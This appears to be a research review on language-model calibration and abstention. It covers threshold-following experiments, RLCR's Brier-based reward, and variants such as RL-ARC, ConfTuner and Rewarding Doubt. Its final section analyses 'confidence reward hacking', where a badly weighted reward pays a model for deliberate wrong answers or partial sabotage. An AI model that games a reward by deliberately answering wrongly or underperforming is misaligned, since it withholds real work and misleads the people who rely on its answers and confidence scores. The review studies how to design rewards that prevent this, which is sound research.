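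| Model | Neither | Rubric stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rubric helped every model, but for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 the consistency check alone helped more than the rubric did. Disagreement between two answers is a sign of likely error, and these models were not making full use of such signs when deciding whether to answer.

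At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. Because abstentions score zero, a total score is negative exactly when the fraction of given answers that are correct is below t. So at t = 0.75, where the penalty is 3, each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. The score does not show whether a model ignored the threshold or correctly applied it to a credence that was too high.

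In other tests, frontier models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100. The questions covered school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Yet the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and answered more than 10% wrongly.

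Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to answer or abstain and to state their confidence, with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The prompt gave the points for a correct answer, an error and "ABSTAIN", but not the confidence threshold for answering. Both the abstention rate and the stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

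Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to answer, counting an answer only if its stated confidence exceeded L/(1 + L). On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, every model still scored below zero, and at such penalties almost any rule that withholds more answers, even at random, improves the score. The result is therefore weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated on this exam. DeepSeek-V3.2's averaged 0.85, with an ECE of 0.74.

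*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a partial response. When the prompt set no threshold, Google's Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. When the prompt did set one, the model adjusted to it but gave too little weight to its own confidence. Each percentage point of added confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold, rather than the full point expected if the model had followed the threshold exactly.

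Which number in the prompt changes matters too. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced payoffs to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever the model declined, they asked for its best guess anyway. That let them count how many errors each policy had prevented and how many right answers it had withheld. They then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100:

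| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays if p is above | Wrong among answers given | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

A hundredfold penalty for errors changed almost nothing, though it should have stopped GPT-5 mini from giving any but its surest answers. The larger credit for abstaining had a big effect, but not as big as it should have. When abstaining earns forty times as much as a correct answer, a model should never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave two thirds of its right answers. In the second row, it abstained too often, holding back 40% of its wrong answers when nearly any guess was worth making. The model seems to have reacted to a prominent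 reward for abstaining without weighing the three payoffs against each other. Its behaviour did stay nearly the same when all three payoffs were multiplied by the same factor, which is correct because the threshold doesn't change.

### Why a high abstention rate proves little

A model can abstain often without following any threshold. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions, withholding nearly all of its errors but also more than 99% of its right answers. Their full prompt combined the payoffs (+1, −1 and +0.4) with a request for stated confidence and five short principles about honesty. With that prompt, the model answered 45% of the questions, withholding 69% of its errors and giving 81% of its right answers.

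Moon breaks threshold-following into three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare a probability with the threshold, and that probability must be a usable estimate of the chance that its answer is right. A prompt that mentions abstention meets the first requirement and can raise the abstention rate even if the model fails the other two.

To separate these, Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The basic prompt followed the template of Kalai and colleagues. In some conditions Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At t = 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it lowered the abstention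 rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

On its own, the 91% might look like a response to a demanding threshold. A model that already declines 93% of questions at t = 0.5 has little room to decline more, but some of the larger models that Moon tested had plenty of room and still barely declined more often. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, declined 38% of questions at t = 0.5 and 41% at t = 0.9.

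Individual questions give a sharper test. A model that declines a question at a low threshold should also decline it at any higher one, unless its credence has changed. Without the extra line, the checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst checkpoint on 40%. Random variation in borderline decisions could produce some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might shift a model's credence. Wording mattered more than the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that allowed abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55%.

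A model that abstains at the same rate at every threshold may still be following the threshold. If its credence is below 0.5 for nearly every question, it should decline nearly all of them at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This could describe the finished version of OLMo 3 7B, which declined about 97% of the questions at every threshold when given the extra line. If so, its credence was far too low. Moon estimated better-calibrated probabilities by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and adjusting the result with graded examples. By those estimates, the models should on average have answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, and they would have been right on 71% of those.

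Moon therefore also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate anything. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, gave the probability that this answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. When Moon posed the same choice in the abstract, with no question or answer attached, the average rose to 0.18. So these models can make the comparison to some extent, but they rarely do when the answer is their own. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with supplied probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

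### Why the studies disagree

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but Moon's small open models did not. Moon used the same template, so the difference most likely comes from the models themselves. For a closer comparison, Moon ran the four finished checkpoints on a sample of SimpleQA questions. They scored below zero at t = 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models had, but unlike the frontier models, none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

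Model size and quality cannot explain everything, because Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both got nearly flat results from strong models. Wang and colleagues' prompt differed in giving only the points and leaving the model to work out the threshold, but this may not matter much, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that described error penalties instead of abstention credit. The type of question may matter more. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, while most questions in the other two studies require reasoning, and a model may be less likely to withhold an answer it has just reasoned its way to. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the questions and the wording separately on the same frontier models. Their frontier models are also all older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

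The large effect of abstention credit on GPT-5 mini also seems to conflict with Moon's results, because t is a credit for abstaining and raising it had no effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns any credit matters more than how much. The two studies also tested very different ranges, with Zong and colleagues raising the credit from 0.4 to 40 and Moon never going above the value of a correct answer.

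If a model won't apply a threshold t, a program can collect a probability for each answer and suppress those below the threshold. The number of answers then cannot rise as t goes up. Moon tried this with the corrected self-assessments. At t = 0.5, this filter scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 0.75 there was no clear difference, and at 0.9 neither policy scored much differently from declining everything.

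Those results relied on corrections fitted to graded answers from the same question sets. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program let through answers to 29% of the questions, and the models scored worse than if they had declined every question. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but at t = 0.5 the program still beat the "I abstain" line.

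## Does adding a Brier score make a model both accurate and calibrated?

In theory it does. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues introduced, adds the Brier score of the stated confidence to the binary correctness reward:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)².

A correct answer (outcome 1) therefore gets a reward of 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one (outcome 0) gets −c². The last two columns below give the average reward for an answer that is right 60% of the time and for one that is right 30% of the time.

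| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 0.6 | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | **0.09** |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

A model that always reports a confidence of 1 scores −0.4 on average when it makes a guess with a 30% chance of being right. It would average 0.09 on the same guess if it reported a confidence of 0.3.

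Putting two goals into one reward could make them pull against each other. The Brier score by itself is perfect for an answer that is sure to be wrong and has a stated confidence of 0, so a model might give up correct answers to look better calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays under RLCR. For an answer with success probability p, the average Brier score is −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), and the average correctness reward is p. Their sum is

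p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, c appears only in the last term, so the best report is c = p and the average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, a model with several candidate answers earns most by giving the likeliest one and stating its true probability. No other pairing of answer and confidence can match it, because the subtracted term is never negative. (The log score offers no such guarantee, however much a correct answer is worth.)

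If the grader counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, saying it with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average. RLCR therefore keeps the binary reward's incentive to answer everything, but each guess now comes with a confidence score that a reader or program can use to decide whether to discard it.

The RLCR reward can also be built from random abstention thresholds. A threshold t is drawn with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, and the answer is submitted only if the confidence c is above t. A correct answer then scores 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t), and an abstention 0. Averaged over t, a correct answer scores 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one scores −c², which is exactly the RLCR reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues,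 2026) analyses the general form of this construction.

So RLCR trains for every risk tolerance at once, but it gives thresholds above 0.9 only 1% of the weight. This may partly explain why Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for one fixed penalty beat a confidence-trained model when the penalty for errors was high, since a penalty of 10 corresponds to a threshold of 0.91.

### What the model writes

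A model trained with RLCR writes its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate reward encourages it to follow this format. Because the confidence comes last, the model can base it on everything it has written.

Damani and colleagues give the example of a question about who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. Their RLCR model gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25, and its analysis included a comment that the person was not well known in the field. The model trained with the binary reward gave a different wrong name with a confidence of 1. The RLCR reward would be −0.06 for the first response and −1 for the second.

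The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO with 32 responses per question. One set of models trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph questions mentioned earlier. The researchers removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that some questions were nearly unanswerable. Another set of models trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection.

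The researchers trained the comparison models on the same questions with the binary reward (RLVR), without training them to state a confidence. To get one, the researchers appended a request for a number after the model's answer.

### HotpotQA

In the table below, the "familiar" figures come from 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs present, and the "unfamiliar" figures are averages over six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answer was correct.

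| Method | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, well within the margin of error of about 3 points on each figure. Most of the improvement in the Brier penalty came from removing a uniform overconfidence, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The RLVR model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost all of its answers, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. If it had stated 0.63 every time, the uninformative baseline from earlier, its Brier penalty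 would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23, compared with the 0.21 that RLCR reached.

RLCR's confidence was more informative on 500 held-out questions that, like those in training, had paragraphs missing. Its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier penalty was 0.19. Stating the average accuracy every time would have given a penalty of 0.25. The model evidently learned to use missing paragraphs, which are an unusually visible reason for doubt.

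On unfamiliar questions, ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.21, and this average combines errors in opposite directions. The RLCR model answered 12% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly and 91% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its ECE was 0.34 on the first and 0.30 on the second. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 0.46 and 0.61 respectively, a difference of only about 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The model seems to have kept a general level of confidence from its training questions, of which it could answer a bit under half, and adjusted it far too little.

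The RLVR model looked better calibrated than the RLCR model on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, but only because its confidence was close to 100% on every question and the questions were easy. The AUROC scores, 0.73 for RLCR and 0.50 for RLVR, are more useful here.

### Would a separate classifier do as well?

The classifier comes close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and it can't harm accuracy because it doesn't change the answering model. But it needs a second large model, both in training and in use. RLCR instead needs longer responses, averaging 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for RLVR.

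The stronger argument for RLCR is its performance on new kinds of questions, where the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58 and RLCR's barely changed. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalizes better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, and can reuse the internal representations that produced the answer.

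One of their tests favours the first of these. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE and Brier penalty on unfamiliar questions both rose to 0.26, about level with the classifier's 0.24 and 0.27. So the written analysis may account for most of RLCR's calibration advantage over the classifier, although skipping a step it always took in training might by itself make the model do worse. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, which means that most of RLCR's improvement over RLVR came from the reward, and the analysis added to it.

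The analysis also helps small classifiers predict whether an answer is correct. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from responses that included the analysis (with the confidence number deleted) than from RLVR responses. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, presumably because it could find the same weaknesses from the solution alone.

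### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

The mathematics results are less favourable to RLCR. The familiar questions here come from three sets of mathematics problems, and the unfamiliar ones come from five sets of other questions.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
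| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On familiar problems, the classifier was as well calibrated as plain RLCR and separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The RLCR model's analyses were generic and often didn't refer to the solution's steps. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They collected 500 of the untrained model's solutions, had the larger model DeepSeek-R1 write a critique of each, and trained the model to imitate the results. The critiques contained no confidence numbers. The warm-up closed the gap with the classifier, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

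The researchers first blamed forgetting, a common side effect of training by imitation. But when they read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because answers in its training had always been numbers. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, but was still lower than plain RLCR's.

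### Using the confidence to choose an answer

When a model answers the same question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence can also improve accuracy. The usual way to combine the answers is a majority vote. If a model answers "Lisbon" twice with confidence 0.3 each and "Porto" once with confidence 0.9, Lisbon wins the majority vote, but Porto wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.6.

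Damani and colleagues compared such methods on seven datasets, using the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. The confidence-weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote, the single most confident answer, or a vote weighted by the probability of the generated text. Averaging several confidence scores for one fixed answer improved calibration only modestly, because the model usually gave similar scores each time.

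Sampling several answers to the same question also makes it possible to check a model's confidence without knowing the correct answer. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, but by less than the RLVR model's.

### Is the accuracy really free?

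Damani and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" in the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In the current version of the paper, they write more cautiously that RLCR maintains strong accuracy, a claim that fits the data better.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR on several models. The next table shows their results beside the original ones, with RLVR accuracy before the arrow and RLCR accuracy after it.

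| Study | Model | Trained on | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 53.9 → 56.2 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9 → 72.7 | 52.5 → 50.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7 → 61.3 | 50.8 → 49.3 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 → 61.8 | 65.5 → 65.6 |
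| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 56.9 → 54.8 | 47.6 → 46.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | 66.6 → 66.0 | 47.2 → 51.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled) | Big-Math | 59.5 → 52.1 | 40.5 → 42.1 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3 → 54.7 | 39.5 → 43.6 |

RLCR lost accuracy on familiar questions in all eight comparisons. Most of the losses are too small to mean much individually, but eight in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, even accounting for shared test questions. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR was more accurate in five comparisons and less accurate in three.

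Tan and colleagues found similar results with Qwen2.5-3B. They split four datasets by difficulty into ten groups of questions. RLCR's reward gave lower accuracy than the binary reward on nine of the ten groups, by at most 2.1 points. The typical loss in accuracy therefore seems to be about a point.

The distilled Llama model is the exception, with a drop of 7.4 points. Lee and Lee had less reason to tune RLCR carefully because they were proposing a competitor to it. Still, the distilled model was the only one in the table that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and many deployed models have a similar history. These results don't contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

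### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee propose RL-ARC, which has the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The model receives RLCR's reward minus an extra penalty. If the answer is correct, the penalty grows with the squared gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the reasoning confidence.

On familiar mathematics problems, RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% with the Llama model. It also had lower ECE than RLCR, 0.18 versus 0.22 for Qwen and 0.25 versus 0.29 for Llama. On unfamiliar questions, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama.

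The extra penalty has a side effect, however, because it makes the reward improper. Suppose both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1. For an answer with success probability p, the best reasoning confidence turns out to be p times the answer confidence, and the extra penalty then averages p(1 − p)c². Setting the slope of the total reward to zero gives a best answer confidence of

c = p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

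For p = 0.5, the reward is highest when the model reports a confidence of 0.4, so a model that maximised this reward would understate its confidence. Smaller weights reduce this bias but don't remove it. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their confidence there will improve ECE whether or not they have learned anything about their reasoning. The gain in ECE is therefore weak evidence that the second confidence is informative. The recovered accuracy is harder to explain this way, and may be a better reason to take the method seriously.

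### Leaving the answers alone

If training the answer and the confidence together causes the problem, one remedy is to train only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) has a model generate its answer first, then treats that answer as part of the question. Reinforcement learning changes only how the model produces its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the answer is already fixed, the model can't improve its score by answering badly, so the log score is safe to use. The method clips the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

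Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

A probe that read the model's internal activations was slightly better calibrated than the trained model on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019 against 0.023. On the medical questions, the probe's ECE was 0.21, nearly twice that of the trained model. Lee and Lee found a similar reversal when they compared a separate confidence estimator with RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. The estimator had a higher AUROC on familiar questions (0.72 against 0.58) but a lower one on unfamiliar questions (0.51 against 0.54). Across these studies, a separate predictor often matches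 or beats a trained model on the questions it learned from, but tends to lose its advantage elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues also tried a version of this approach. They took their trained RLVR model and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the RLVR model's outputs had become too uniform to learn from, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. *Rewarding Doubt* also held the answers fixed and reached a high AUROC, so the starting model is the more likely cause of the low AUROC here.

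*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's confidence without reinforcement learning. Before writing its confidence, a model assigns a probability to each possible number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner computes the squared error for each number, averages these errors weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower the average. Reinforcement learning estimates the same average by sampling one number at a time, which is noisier.

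The average Brier score is lowest when the model always states the number closest to the true chance of being correct. A well-trained model would therefore write "67" nearly every time for an answer with a two-in-three chance of being correct, instead of mixing higher and lower numbers.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and averaged ECE over that dataset and four others:

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Five-dataset average, before | Five-dataset average, after |
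|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

After training with the same proper scoring rule on the same questions, one model was almost perfectly calibrated, while another was still badly overconfident on the dataset it had trained on. Proving which confidence report is best apparently does little to predict how close a given model will get to it.

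### When the options are fixed

When a task offers a short list of options, the model's probability for each option can serve directly as its confidence. But as explained earlier, the binary reward teaches a model that is rightly 60% sure of option A and 40% sure of option B to pick A every time, so its probabilities no longer match each option's chance of being correct.

A small change to the reward prevents this. The model still samples an option, but its reward is now y − q, where q is the probability it gave that option and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. When the model's probabilities match the true 60/40 odds, choosing A earns 0.6 − 0.6 on average and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.4. Both are zero, so the reward doesn't push the model's probabilities away from the true ones.

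This reward is closely related to the Brier score. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln q, which equals the gradient of q divided by q. Writing ∇ for the gradient and averaging over the options the model might sample gives

Σ q · (y − q) · ∇q / q = Σ (y − q)∇q.

The Brier score summed over all options is −Σ (y − q)², and its gradient is 2Σ (y − q)∇q. The average update, Σ (y − q)∇q, is half of that gradient. With only two options, the two terms in the sum are equal, so half the gradient is the full gradient of the ordinary Brier score for a single probability.

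The identity holds only if the training program treats the q inside the reward as a fixed number. If the program also accounted for how changing the model changes the reward, the model in the example would settle at 55% for A instead of 60%.

Training doesn't require sampling when the correct option is known. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) design a small model that routes legal documents to the right office, and they apply proper scoring rules directly to its probabilities. They note that this reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient, without the variance that sampling adds. Sampling is still necessary when a model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, because no program can average over every possible chain of reasoning.

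### Forecasts and lists of answers

Forecasting is the simplest case for a scoring rule. When a model is asked whether a bill will pass by June, its whole answer is a probability. Like Brier's weather forecasters, the model can't switch to an easier answer or give a wrong one on purpose, so training with the Brier score doesn't require a separate correctness reward.

Following forecasting research by Turtel and colleagues (2025), Damani and colleagues did not divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two responses with different rewards, that division produces advantages of +1 and −1 whether the forecasts were 0.50 and 0.52 or 0.01 and 0.99, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

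A doctor with an unclear case wants several possible diagnoses, each with a probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to such lists. Its model, Qwen3-8B, gives three different answers with a confidence for each. Its reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. The paper compared this model with an ordinary RLCR model that answered each question three separate times.

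| Task | Method | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | ECE of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | RLCR, three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Medical diagnosis | One list of three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | RLCR, three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | One list of three | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | RLCR, three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
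| Programming | One list of three | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The lists contained more correct answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens as three separate responses. But in diagnosis, the first answer was right much less often, at least partly because the reward is the same whether the correct diagnosis is listed first or third. The ordinary model would be better for a hospital that acts on the top suggestion, while the new one would be better for a hospital that uses the list to decide which tests to order.

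Calibration on HotpotQA was poor because the three confidences tended to add up to 1, as though one of the answers had to be correct, although the correct answer appeared in fewer than 30% of the lists. In principle the reward should have fixed this, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, and Puri and colleagues report that exploration during training did not overcome the tendency.

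### From small models to large ones

These researchers trained only models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all of the questions have short answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, so the incentive would be the same for a frontier model. How well training follows the incentive has to be tested, and the small models already differ a good deal. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar questions the newer model did slightly better, with a final ECE of 0.17 against 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B, but two models are too few to show a trend.

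Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work about as well on larger models, which they lacked the computing power to test. Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner can improve calibration for answers from GPT-4o, a much larger model whose weights they could not change. This suggests that developers could save money by using a small model to supply the confidence for a large one, though separate predictors have tended to do badly on unfamiliar questions.

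Frontier models also do many tasks that have no single correct answer. A report or a large change to a program can be partly right, and Tan and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover partial credit.

According to Antunes and colleagues, TypeSafe calls the final training stage of its commercial model Jev "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Jev chooses among options or answers yes-or-no questions, and it returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe has not published the method, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward is a proper scoring rule. Antunes and colleagues also cite an independent comparison in which testers swapped the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no". About half of Jev's answers changed, so its probabilities depend partly on the labels.

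## When does a scoring rule pay a model to answer wrongly?

A scoring rule favors answering wrongly whenever a wrong answer with low confidence scores higher than an honest attempt. The simplest case is a reward that consists only of the negative Brier score. A model that answers every question with "banana" and a confidence of 0 is always wrong and always correctly predicts that it will be, so it gets 0, the highest possible reward. A model that tries its best, has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence averages −0.24.

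Tan and colleagues use the term *confidence reward hacking* for answering wrongly, or declining if the grader counts that as wrong, because it earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. The Brier score is still proper here, because 0 is the true chance that "banana" is right, but a rule can be proper without rewarding the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right.

### How much can the confidence score count?

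RLCR blocks this exploit by adding 1 for a correct answer, but the size of that bonus matters. Write f(c) for the reward when an answer with confidence c is correct, and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. If the Brier score has a weight of k, then

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc².

An honest model states c = p, so its average reward is

p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p) = p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k(1 − p)).

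A deliberate error with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, which is more than the expected reward of an honest attempt whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 1 − 1/k. This never happens with k = 1, as in RLCR. With k = 2 it happens whenever p is below 50%, and with k = 4 whenever p is below 75%. If the log score replaces the Brier score, with the same bonus of 1 for a correct answer, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward when p is below about 65%.

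| Average reward for an honest attempt | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Every negative number in the table marks a case where the model would do better to write "banana" and 0.

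Partial sabotage can also raise the reward. Suppose k = 2 and the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it tries properly and states 0.3, its average reward is −0.12. If it instead tries properly one time in three, writes nonsense the other two times, and always states 0.1, it is right 10% of the time. Its stated confidence is still accurate, but its average reward rises to −0.08. To rule out every such scheme, the average reward for honest answers has to rise with p over the whole range from 0 to 1.

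### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward with smooth f and g is safe from this exploit exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Fair odds:** at every confidence c, a small increase in confidence costs c/(1 − c) times as much when the answer is wrong as it gains when the answer is right.
- **Right direction:** as c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- **No penalty for being right:** as c approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

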